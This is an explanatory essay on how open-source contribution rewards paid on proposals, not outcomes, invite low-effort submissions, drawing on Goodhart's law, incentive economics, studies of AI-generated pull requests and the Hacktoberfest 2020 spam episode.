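# How contribution rewards distort work when they are paid on proposals rather than completed outcomes

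## The steps between a proposal and a result, and Goodhart's law

A contribution reward is something of value, such as money, a prize, points or public credit, that an organisation offers to outsiders who help with its work. Software projects, online encyclopedias and companies looking for security flaws in their products use such rewards. They all want an *outcome*, such as safer software or a better article, but many of them pay for a *proposal*. A proposal here means anything a contributor submits for others to judge, such as a code change, a bug report, an edit or an idea. Before a proposal leads to an outcome, a reviewer has to decide that it is good enough to use (*acceptance*), and somebody has to finish the work and put it into use (*completion*). An organisation that cannot pay for the outcome itself pays for something measurable in its place, a *proxy*. The number of proposals is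 a popular proxy because it is easy to count.

All four steps are easy to observe in open-source software because most of the work happens in public. An open-source project publishes its code for anyone to read, copy and change. Its *maintainers*, many of them volunteers, run the project and decide what goes into it.

### One repair, from proposal to outcome

Suppose a free calendar program shows appointments an hour late after the clocks change. A user copies the code, corrects the faulty lines and opens a *pull request* on GitHub, the website that hosts much of the world's open-source work. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines this as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch, a parallel version of the code, into another. The pull request can be counted as soon as it opens, when only the contributor has done any work, perhaps an evening spent tracking down the fault and writing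 a test for it.

A maintainer then reads the changed lines, looks at the results of the automatic tests and often asks for revisions, then either closes the pull request or *merges* it, which means adding the changes to the project's own code. This takes time even when the maintainer rejects the proposal. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) mentions contributions that need so much work that writing the change from scratch would be faster. With AI tools, a contributor can now generate a pull request in seconds, as GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* points out, while reviewing one takes as much effort as before. One maintainer quoted in GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* wanted to know how much time to give to "something that you didn't spend any time on".

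Projects tend to accept proposals quickly if they accept them at all. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers 42,957 merged pull requests in Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis. The median wait was 0.60 days for those with a written description and 0.03 days, under an hour, for those without. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) reports that in nf-core, a community that maintains shared data-analysis pipelines, pull requests linked to a logged bug or request took a median of 0.87 days, against 0.26 for the rest. These medians leave out every pull request that nobody merged, so they make the queue look faster than it is.

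A merge also does not prove that a person looked at the code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examines pull requests by AI coding agents, programs that write and submit code largely on their own. In its curated sample, 57.7% of the merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of creation. Those that received a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Software sometimes does the merging, and the records do not show which merges it made. An organiser who pays on merges is therefore paying for decisions that vary widely in quality.

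Our calendar repair has gone into the code, but no user has it yet. To complete the work, a maintainer must bundle the repair with other changes, check that they work together and release a new version, which users then install. That takes a day in some projects and half a year in others. Releases, installations and closed bug reports can all be counted, though later and with more effort than pull requests. A bug report or an idea is even further from a result, because its author may have no part in the work that turns it into something usable.

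The outcome is that people stop missing appointments. Nobody can be sure of that until the clocks next change, which may be months away, and even then the evidence is mostly that nobody complains. The repair might also have broken the calendar in a country with different clock rules. Users get the benefit, while the maintainers have to keep the new code working for years. GitHub describes this imbalance as credit for the contributor and a maintenance burden for the maintainer.

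### Why organisers pay early

Organisers have decent reasons for paying at the first step, even though it looks perverse. The obvious one is that proposals are easy to count. Braganza (2019) observes in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* that the parts of a goal that are easiest to quantify are the most likely to end up in the proxy, while other parts are costly to assess or appear only in the long run. An outcome such as fewer missed appointments has no clear author or date, unlike a pull request. If one person reported the fault, another repaired it, a reviewer caught a mistake in the repair and a maintainer shipped it, any division of a prize among the four will leave someone dissatisfied.

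Another reason to reward proposals is to encourage newcomers. When projects ran on mailing lists, a would-be contributor had to subscribe, learn the customs, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. According to GitHub, this effort filtered for people who had engaged with a project but also kept others out. Many projects tried to lower the barrier by using pull requests and labeling easy first tasks. Small rewards for first attempts have the same aim. The best-known example is Hacktoberfest, a yearly event that gave people T-shirts for pull requests.

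Early payment also spares contributors a risk they cannot control. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) lists factors that earlier research had linked to a pull request's latency, the time from submission to closure. Contributors control some of these factors, such as the size of the change, but not whether a maintainer is available or how many pull requests are already open. A contributor whose pay depends on a merge therefore depends partly on a maintainer having time.

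A *bounty* is a sum offered to whoever delivers a stated result, such as a confirmed security flaw. It is paid when the result is accepted, a step later than a reward for proposals, but more steps remain before the program is repaired.

As long as a proposal took an evening's work, the number of proposals was a reasonable guide to how much useful work was being done. The number may become a worse guide once proposals earn a prize, a problem that economists, psychologists and anthropologists encountered before open-source projects did.

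### Goodhart, Campbell, Strathern and Kerr

The British economist Charles Goodhart met the problem in monetary policy. In 1971 the UK authorities adopted a new way of managing money. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), the reprint of a 1975 paper, called the experience troublesome and at times unhappy. Central banks of the period wanted to control inflation, so they chose a target they might be able to manage, the measure of the money supply that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down, most severely for the measures chosen as targets. Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once somebody tries to use it to control things. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart described this as a "humorous, throwaway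 line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The version most people know is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the spread of auditing in British universities. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart's Law* that she was writing about examination performance in that passage.

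The shortened version of Goodhart's law leaves out that Goodhart's trouble came from targeting one quantity in the hope of moving another. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure. Smallpox infections are also a good target for anyone trying to eliminate smallpox. On this reading, the law is not an objection to targets in general, and it implies aiming at the thing you care about even when a related thing is easier to measure. Davies adds that doing so doesn't rule out gaming.

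Donald Campbell, an American psychologist writing about the evaluation of social programmes, had reached a similar conclusion slightly earlier and, as Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, independently. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Campbell's law, as it is now known, holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will damage the activity it was meant to monitor. The law therefore covers damage to the work as well as to the statistics. One of Campbell's examples fits contribution rewards closely. An employment office that judged its staff by the number of cases they handled got quick, ineffective interviews. Judging them by the number of people they placed in jobs tied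 the reward more closely to results, but it made staff concentrate on the easiest cases and neglect those who most needed help.

Steven Kerr, a management scholar, applied the point to organisations in his 1975 article *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, updated in 1995. He begins by observing that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or at least pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. In the calendar project, A is opening pull requests and B is a calendar that shows the right time.

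*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) argued against Kerr that rewarding one thing while hoping for another is sometimes sensible, because organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once and rewards that look inconsistent can help them do so. A volunteer project has this problem if it wants sound code this month and new maintainers in three years. A prize for first pull requests may help it gain maintainers but make the code worse. To judge whether the prize was a mistake, one has to know how many of the newcomers stayed as well as how many pull requests were poor.

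### Four ways the proxy fails

"Goodhart's law" now covers several different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In the paper's notation, G is the goal and M is the measure, and a Goodhart effect occurs when optimising M causes the statistical relationship between the two to collapse. The organiser of a reward is the "regulator" in the paper's terms, and a contributor is an "agent".

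*Regressional* Goodhart requires only noise. In the simplest model, M = G + ε, where ε is random error, so selecting for high M selects partly for high G and partly for a lucky ε. Suppose the calendar project gives a prize to the ten people with the most pull requests. Some of them did a lot of good work, and others happened to pick a part of the program with many tiny faults. The winners will be better than average but worse than their totals suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. How much harm it does depends on the distribution of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model and finds that normally distributed error produces only a very weak effect. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are fairly common, M and G become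 *negatively* correlated among the top scores. On a leaderboard where a few people can inflate their totals without limit, the people at the very top would then tend to be worse contributors than those just below them.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The calendar's maintainers can read every pull request when they receive twenty a month, and months with more pull requests are better for the project. They cannot keep up once the number reaches four hundred. Careful repairs then wait behind trivial ones, some of their authors give up, and each further pull request makes things slightly worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

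In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Suppose the organiser wants to report an impressive total, so they tell contributors to submit every corrected line as a separate pull request. The total rises, but the calendar is no better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who changes the grades.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone else with a different goal. Its best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras. A contributor who wants the prize can open a pull request that changes "do not" to "don't" in the instructions. The full equivalent of breeding cobras would be to plant a fault in one pull request and collect a reward for fixing it in the next. Contributors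 don't have to be malicious, though, because it is enough that their goals differ from the project's. GitHub says that most act in good faith and that many want to learn, to be visible or to advance their careers.

Goodhart later helped formalize this effect in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models people who can inflate a characteristic used to calculate their score. Each person weighs the gain in score against the cost of faking. If the score gives the characteristic a weight β, and faking an amount a costs ca²/2, the best choice is a = β/c. Doubling the reward doubles the faking, and so does halving its cost. The model concerns prediction by statistical regression and doesn't include a review queue, but the same ratio applies to pull requests. A tool that produces plausible ones with almost no effort has the same effect on gaming as a much larger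 reward.

For rewards paid on proposals, the adversarial and extremal variants cause most of the harm. Regressional error sends some prizes to the wrong people, and an organiser can undo a causal mistake by withdrawing the instruction. In the adversarial variant, people keep submitting low-effort proposals for as long as the reward lasts. These proposals waste more than the prize money because reviewing them takes a lot of work. Enough of them push the project into the extremal region, where the burden falls on maintainers and on careful contributors who never sought the prize. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a study of security changes written by AI, provides some evidence of congestion. In projects with many open pull requests, a new one had lower odds of being merged (an odds ratio of 0.82). This is a correlation, and crowded projects may differ from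 quiet ones in other ways.

Whether a reward of this kind does net harm depends on what would happen if everyone pursued only the proxy. Braganza represents the proxy and the goal as two arrows and uses the cosine of the angle between them to measure the information the proxy carries. When the cosine is positive, even people who care only about the proxy do the goal some good. When it is zero, they waste their effort, and when it is negative, they do harm. A prize for pull requests can help at first, in a quiet project with time to read everything, then do harm as the queue grows. In Braganza's simulations, how far a system drifts towards its proxy depends on both the angle and how strongly the people in it want to do the job well for its own sake. Volunteers often want this before anyone offers them a prize.

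## Why a reward for proposals attracts cheap proposals

Suppose the calendar project offers a reward and receives two kinds of proposal. For a *careful proposal*, a contributor finds a fault, repairs it and tests the repair, which takes $40 worth of effort. Maintainers accept such a proposal with probability 0.6. For a *low-effort proposal*, a contributor writes something quickly to collect the reward, with $5 worth of effort, and maintainers accept it with probability 0.02. All figures in this example are made up for illustration.

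### Paying on submission and paying on acceptance

If the project pays $10 per submission, the careful contributor loses $30 and the low-effort one earns $5. A larger reward doesn't help. At $50, the careful contributor makes $10, but the low-effort one makes $45 and can submit several proposals in an evening. Because the project pays for every submission, earnings don't depend on quality, and the proposal that takes the least work always earns the largest profit. Some careful work may still come from people who would have done it anyway.

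Now suppose the project pays only when a maintainer accepts the proposal. The contributor spends the cost c either way and receives the reward R with probability p, so the expected profit is pR − c. The *break-even reward*, the smallest reward that covers the contributor's cost on average, is therefore c/p. For careful work it is $40/0.6, or about $67. For low-effort work it is $5/0.02, or $250. Any reward between the two attracts only careful work. At $100, for example, a careful contributor can expect to make $20 per proposal and a low-effort one to lose $3, so the project doesn't have to know beforehand which contributors are careful.

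### When drafting costs almost nothing

An AI tool now cuts the cost of a low-effort draft to $1. The break-even reward for such a draft drops to $50, below the $67 that careful work needs, so no reward attracts only careful work any longer. An offer of $60 would attract only low-effort proposals, while $100 would attract both kinds. Paying only for accepted work then doesn't keep low-effort proposals out, as the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, learned from their bug bounty.

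Write c_H and p_H for the cost and acceptance probability of careful work, and c_L and p_L for those of low-effort work. A reward that attracts only careful work exists when

c_L/p_L > c_H/p_H.

The same condition can be written as c_L/c_H > p_L/p_H. A low-effort proposal is one-thirtieth as likely to be accepted as a careful one, so it gives a better return only if it costs less than one-thirtieth as much to draft, which in this example is $1.33. Its cost has fallen from one-eighth of a careful proposal's to one-fortieth, so it now gives the better return.

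AI tools preserve the separation if they make careful and low-effort work cheaper by the same proportion. If both costs fell by 80%, to $8 for careful work and $1 for low-effort work, the break-even rewards would be about $13 and $50, and the project could get careful work for much less than before. The problem arises when drafting gets much cheaper but checking does not. Stricter reviewing would also restore the separation. With drafts at $1, maintainers would have to accept fewer than one in 67 low-effort proposals, instead of one in 50, without rejecting more of the careful ones.

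The condition applies to a single contributor as well as to two different people. Someone with $40 worth of effort to spend can make one careful proposal and expect a profit of $20 from the $100 reward. If they write forty $1 drafts instead, they can expect a profit of $40. When a draft cost $5, the same effort produced only eight drafts, with an expected loss of $24. A contributor who used to do careful work for the prize now has a reason to stop, so the project can't solve the problem just by keeping out a few people who act in bad faith.

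Maintainers seem to accept few low-effort proposals. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", a common name for worthless AI-generated material. They found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026, of which maintainers had merged 11, or 0.6%. Two projects supplied 42% of the sample and merged none of theirs, so the rate in the other projects was about 1.1%. At that rate, if each draft costs $1, low-effort proposals would break even at a reward of about $95, so a reward of $80 would still attract only careful work.

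I would be wrong, however, to read 1.1% as the chance that a low-effort proposal succeeds.

Maintainers usually apply the label when they reject something, so the count leaves out cheap proposals that fooled them. Drafts may also cost less than $1. If each cost ten cents, the break-even reward at the same 1.1% would be about $9.

Raskin and colleagues also found that contributors opened 62 such pull requests in January 2026 and between 327 and 342 in each month from May to July. Part of the rise may only reflect more maintainers using the term. Most of the 1,074 contributors opened only one, although the busiest opened 52, so a queue can evidently fill up without anyone mass-producing proposals.

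Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a market where this kind of separation broke down. On Freelancer.com, employers post small coding jobs, and workers apply with a short written proposal and an asking price. Before AI writing tools were common, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, with bids ranging from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After the tools spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, better tailoring was associated with less effort.

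To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written signals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the weaker hires. Lower wages wouldn't help maintainers in the same way, because a bad pull request takes time to review no matter what its author would have charged.

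When people can't trust proposals, they tend to rely on whatever else they can see. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer who knows each applicant's qualifications and work history but must infer the rest from reports that applicants can polish. The more applicants with equally good records differ in how easily they can manipulate those reports, the closer the best hiring rule gets to selecting on the record alone. Selecting that way would have worked badly on Freelancer.com, where reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. In a volunteer project, it would shut out newcomers. Qian and Yu therefore propose admitting applicants with strong records directly and keeping a second route, based on reports, for some of the others.

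### Moving the payment to completion

The calendar project could instead pay only once a repair is finished and in use. A careful contributor then has to answer the reviewer's comments and help get the repair into a release, which raises the cost to $50, with a 0.5 probability of getting that far. The low-effort contributor does no extra work, so the cost stays at $1, but only one such proposal in five hundred reaches users. The break-even reward becomes $100 for the careful contributor and $500 for the low-effort one, so a reward between those amounts again attracts only careful contributors.

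| The project pays on | Cost of a low-effort draft | Careful break-even | Low-effort break-even | Rewards that attract only careful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | $5 | $40 | $5 | None |
| Acceptance | $5 | $67 | $250 | $67 to $250 |
| Acceptance | $1 | $67 | $50 | None |
| Completion | $1 | $100 | $500 | $100 to $500 |

Delaying payment until completion helps here because the extra step catches bad work. Five in six of the accepted careful proposals are completed, but only one in ten of the accepted low-effort ones are. If half of each kind were dropped for unrelated reasons, such as a maintainer going on leave, and the costs stayed at $40 and $1, the break-even rewards would double to $133 and $100. Low-effort work would still break even at a lower reward. A project that releases merged work without further checks therefore gains little from paying at release.

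Completion pay also makes careful work more expensive. An $80 reward, which would be ample if paid on acceptance, attracts nobody if paid on completion because it is below both break-even points. Once a draft costs less than 20 cents, completion pay no longer separates careful proposals from cheap ones.

### The cost of reviewing

The project also gains or loses money on each proposal. In the case where a draft costs $1 and the project pays $100 on acceptance, reviewing any proposal costs the project $15 of a maintainer's time. Accepted careful work is worth $200 to the project, and accepted low-effort work is worth nothing. On average, a careful proposal gains the project 0.6 × ($200 − $100) − $15, or $45, while a low-effort one costs it 0.02 × $100 + $15, or $17. About 2.6 low-effort proposals therefore cancel the benefit of one careful proposal.

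Only $2 of that $17 is prize money, so an organiser who tracks just the prize budget will miss most of the loss. Suppose ten careful proposals and thirty low-effort ones arrive. On average, the project pays out $660 in prizes, of which $600, or 91%, goes to careful work. Reviewing all forty proposals costs another $600. The accepted work is worth $1,200, so the project ends up $60 worse off than if it had offered no reward and received no proposals.

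The contributor's gain can be much smaller than the harm to the project. Someone who submits fifty drafts that cost $1 each to produce can expect one acceptance and a profit of $50. The project spends $850 on that person, including $750 on reviewing.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Respondents were mostly concerned about missing work rather than the use of AI itself. They were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, came with reasons and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, a burden that Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". Asking for them up front should add more work to a low-effort proposal than to a careful one,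 whose author has already done most of it. That difference shrinks if a tool can also produce a convincing explanation and tests that prove very little.

The flat $15 doesn't reflect how much the work of checking a proposal varies. Among the maintainers' reasons that Raskin and colleagues collected, software can detect a failed build, but it takes someone who knows the program to recognize an incorrect fix or a repair for a fault that never occurs. Maintainers often save time by not explaining their decisions. They gave no reason in 439 cases, and in 117 they said only that the work looked AI-generated.

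Dismissing proposals quickly saves reviewers time, but it can also lead them to reject careful work. If this halved a careful proposal's chance of acceptance to 0.3, its break-even reward would rise to $133. The $100 offer would then no longer attract careful work, but low-effort proposals would keep coming. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects in which the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than its researchers estimated it would have been without the change. Worse proposals, more cautious reviewers or both could explain the drop.

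### Effort moves to the task that pays

The two-type model gives contributors a choice between two fixed options, but real contributors divide their time among many activities, only some of which an organiser can count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic treatment of this problem. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covers. Both can be right, because a bonus affects both how much effort people make and how they divide it.

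In the paper's terms, a principal (the organiser) pays an agent (the contributor) whose effort goes into several tasks. Suppose the principal can measure task 1 but not task 2. If the agent does some of both, the best bonus rate on task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the principal's benefits from a little more work on tasks 1 and 2. The C terms describe how the agent's cost of effort rises, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of task 2 that the agent gives up for each extra unit of task 1. The numerator is the value of extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator equals 1 if the agent is indifferent to risk, and it reduces the bonus if the agent dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ₁²).

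Suppose one more pull request from such an agent is worth $100 to the calendar project and an hour of testing is worth $60. If each extra pull request displaces half an hour of testing, the best bonus is $70. If it displaces two hours, the best bonus is minus $20, so the project should discourage pull requests. When doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the formula favours a larger bonus, because paying for the measured task brings in more of both.

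Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best bonus can be zero, even for an agent indifferent to risk. They imagine a homeowner who hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor is content to work a certain number of hours without extra pay and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between speed and the unmeasured qualities, so on a fixed wage he divides them as the homeowner wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, moves all his attention to speed. The job is then worthless, because the model assumes it has no value without some attention to the unmeasured qualities.

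Few people are so sensitive to a one-dollar bonus, and a hasty repair is usually worth something. But the assumption that people will do some work unpaid fits volunteers very well. A project open to everyone can't copy the fixed wage, because paying the same sum to whoever turns up would reward submission. The closest it can come is to offer outsiders no bonus, perhaps while paying a few maintainers a salary.

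In the paper's model, strong rewards for output also suit people who own the equipment they use, because they bear the loss if they wear it out. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Like a franchisee, somebody who earns money per pull request has a strong incentive to produce, but the maintainers have to look after the code.

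One remedy in the paper is to put easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. A software project might pay outsiders to reproduce reported faults, because it can check the results, and leave design decisions to its maintainers. Tasks are harder to separate when they belong to the same piece of work, as a repair and its testing do. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) said his thinking had moved from narrow models of performance pay towards whole systems of incentives, many of them not financial.

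### When the measure and the value point in different directions

The economist George Baker, in papers published in 1992 and 2002, analysed a distortion that arises even if tasks don't compete for anyone's time. The agent works where effort moves the measure, which may not be where it creates value. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version with two activities, a₁ and a₂. The value to the principal is y and the performance measure is p (no longer a probability):

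y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + ε

p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + φ.

The f's are the effects of each activity on value, the g's are its effects on the measure, and ε and φ are random noise. The agent receives s + bp, a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate b, and bears a cost of ½a₁² + ½a₂². An agent indifferent to risk chooses a₁ = g₁b and a₂ = g₂b. The f's appear nowhere in that choice. The bonus rate that produces the most value net of effort is

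b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²) = (|f|/|g|) cos θ,

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two sets of effects, drawn as arrows, and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of lengths corrects for scale: if a little effort moves the measure a lot, the bonus per unit should be small. The cosine, which Braganza also uses, corrects for alignment.

In the calendar project, let a₁ be effort spent writing changes and a₂ effort spent checking them, with y = 3a₁ + 4a₂ on average. If the reward depends only on the number of pull requests, p = a₁ and the best bonus rate is 3. Contributors write changes and check nothing. The net gain is 4.5, or 36% of the 12.5 available if the project could pay for value directly. The best possible share is always cos²θ. Doubling the bonus to 6 reduces the gain to zero, and anything higher does net harm. If the project could give checking equal weight, so that p =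 a₁ + a₂, the best bonus rate would be 3.5 and the share would rise to 98%.

The result is much worse if the second activity is pure padding, such as splitting one repair into several pull requests. With y = a₁ and p = a₁ + 3a₂, the best bonus rate is only 0.1, and the project captures 10% of the available gain. Gibbons describes a real case of padding at the American retailer Sears, which paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Incentive pay can work well where a job is narrow and easy to monitor. Gibbons cites a car-windscreen installation firm that got more output after switching from salaries to payment per piece.

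Baker's analysis, which Gibbons summarizes as "alignment is more important than noise," also shows why past statistics are a poor guide to choosing a measure. A successful release of the calendar might bring in many users, who report more faults, open more pull requests and make the project more valuable. Pull requests and value would then rise and fall together for years. But new users would be driving both, so the correlation is little help in predicting what people will do once each pull request earns money.

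### Risk, learning and pride in the work

In the two-type model, contributors care only about their average profit. In practice, a careful contributor who gets nothing four times in ten may want more than the $67 break-even reward.

It also ignores learning. A newcomer might put in the full $40 of effort and still have only a 0.2 chance of acceptance, so they would need a $200 reward to break even. A $100 prize on acceptance would be too small to attract them, even if a few rounds of feedback would have raised their chances to 0.6. In a survey that Rahman and colleagues cite, about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. For a project short of future maintainers, making a small payment for a serious first attempt could be worth more than the attempt itself. But low-effort contributors also learn, and may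 discover which trivial changes a busy maintainer tends to accept with little review.

Pride in the work lowers the reward a contributor needs to do it carefully. Suppose a contributor gets $20 worth of satisfaction from doing a repair properly, whether or not anyone accepts it. The net cost of careful work falls to $20 and its break-even reward to $33, below the $50 that low-effort work needs even when a draft costs $1. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) reach the related conclusion that firms that measure some parts of performance better than others do best to hire managers whose own preferences lean towards the poorly measured parts. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) also question the usual advice to appoint managers who share investors' preferences across a company's goals. An open project can't choose its contributors in this way, but the size of the reward affects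 who contributes. In the example, $40 on acceptance would attract people who take pride in the work but would be too little for everyone else.

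## Hacktoberfest and the free T-shirt

Even a T-shirt can attract low-effort proposals if people earn it by submitting and a submission takes a minute to write. DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers, learned this from Hacktoberfest, the October event it started in 2014 to bring newcomers into open-source software and promote itself to programmers. In the first year, it asked participants for 50 commits, or saved sets of changes; 676 people signed up and 505 finished, according to DigitalOcean (2018). By the next year, participants had to meet the more familiar requirement of opening at least four pull requests on projects hosted on GitHub, according to GitHub's *Hacktoberfest* (2015).

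### What counted before October 2020

The rules for earning the shirt were looser than later accounts suggest. Under the 2019 rules, reproduced in *Getting started with Hacktoberfest*, participants could send their four pull requests to any public *repository* (a project's store of code) on GitHub. A pull request counted unless a maintainer labeled it invalid within seven days. *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, based on an interview with Phoebe Quincy, who led the event for DigitalOcean, instead describes the original offer as a shirt for four *accepted* pull requests.

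The same rule applied when the 2020 event opened. Ranade told newcomers in *Answering your Frequently Asked Questions about Hacktoberfest* that pull requests didn't have to be merged, so long as no maintainer had marked them invalid. Participants could send them to their own repository or a friend's. DigitalOcean was therefore rewarding submissions and giving maintainers a veto. If a maintainer was on holiday or too busy to apply labels, every low-effort pull request counted.

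The number of pull requests that maintainers labelled invalid had already grown sixfold, from 1,861 in 2017 (0.8% of the total) to 11,083 in 2018 (2.7%). DigitalOcean's *Hacktoberfest is back for year 5* explains that the company raised the requirement to five pull requests in 2018 partly to put more focus on contributions. Careful and careless people alike then had to do more work to earn a shirt. DigitalOcean also offered 50,000 shirts that year, up from about 32,000 shipped in 2017.

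For 2019, DigitalOcean went back to requiring four pull requests and introduced the seven-day window (*Hacktoberfest is back for year six*, 2019). It also began to block repositories that invited people to add their name to a file. DigitalOcean's *Recapping Hacktoberfest 6* reported 483,127 pull requests that year. Maintainers labelled only 3,712 of them as spam, which is 0.8% again. The problem seemed to be under control, although the counts for 2018 and 2019 may cover different labels.

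### The flood of 2020

In 2020, a YouTube video taught thousands of people to make meaningless pull requests for the shirt. Some added a useless comment to a line of code, and others proposed incorrect punctuation in a project's documentation. DigitalOcean later said that neither it nor GitHub had ever seen as many poor contributions as arrived between September 30 and October 3.

Domenic Denicola was then a maintainer of the HTML Standard, the specification of the language behind web pages. He wrote on domenic.me that its repository was receiving about four spam pull requests an hour, before October had begun in his time zone. One added the heading "Great Work" to the project's introductory page. The maintainers had closed 11 so far that day. Each had sent a notification to the 485 people who followed the repository, for a total of more than 5,000. A maintainer also had to open each pull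 request, judge whether it was spam, close it, label it, lock the discussion against further spam and report the sender to GitHub.

Labelling did little to discourage the senders. Denicola pointed out that they could move on to other repositories until they found one where nobody applied the label in time. Someone who wanted to get four low-effort pull requests through would need to send eight on average if maintainers caught half of them, and forty if they caught 90%. Unless people gave up, better policing would therefore have produced more spam. DigitalOcean threatened in its published rules to exclude anyone whom a maintainer reported for spam, but it only began banning repeat offenders in 2021.

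Maintainers hadn't agreed to take part. They could email DigitalOcean to opt their repositories out, but only if they knew about the event. Denicola called Hacktoberfest "a corporate-sponsored distributed denial of service attack", after the technique of swamping a computer with requests from many places at once.

GitHub responded with a setting that let maintainers temporarily stop newcomers from opening pull requests. Each project had to turn it on, so InfoQ's *Hacked off with Hacktoberfest* predicted that spammers would look for less well-known repositories. The setting also stopped genuine first-time contributors, the people the event was meant to attract, from opening pull requests or reporting faults.

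### The new rules

DigitalOcean changed the rules during the event. From October 3, projects had to opt in by adding a "hacktoberfest" tag to their repository, according to an update to the company's *Announcing Hacktoberfest 2020* (2020). This change alone would still have let people earn shirts for submitting proposals, but only if they sent them to maintainers who had volunteered to receive them. The number of tagged projects rose from around 2,000 on October 3 to around 63,000 at the end of the month.

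The second change rewarded accepted pull requests instead of submitted ones. A pull request now counted only if a maintainer merged it, approved it or labeled it "hacktoberfest-accepted". The label also worked in repositories without the tag, so a maintainer could opt in for a single pull request. Pull requests that maintainers ignored didn't count, so maintainers no longer had to label spam to exclude it. The reward still didn't depend on completed work, because a maintainer could approve a change and never merge it.

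DigitalOcean still counted valid pull requests made before the rule change. Its *Hacktoberfest recap 2020* reports 114,944 of these and 269,331 that qualified through a maintainer's acceptance. About three in ten of the pull requests that counted that year therefore qualified under the old rule, in the first three days of the month.

DigitalOcean also extended the review window from seven days to fourteen. In *re-evaluate and discuss participation rules*, a public discussion among organisers and participants, an organiser said this would let maintainers correct mistakes and give DigitalOcean more time to react to spam and block repositories. With the acceptance rule, the longer window delayed the reward until some time after acceptance. The review was still too short and too narrow in scope to show whether a contributed change reached users or worked for them. DigitalOcean cut the window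 back to seven days in 2021.

The longer window could also hurt honest contributors. In *Hacktoberfest 2020* (2020), a discussion on the NixOS software project's forum, one contributor described sending all their pull requests to the project in the last days of October. The project then removed its tag before the two weeks were up, so none of the pull requests counted. Others objected to the acceptance rule because some projects take a year to merge anything and maintainers of small or neglected projects might never have heard of the event.

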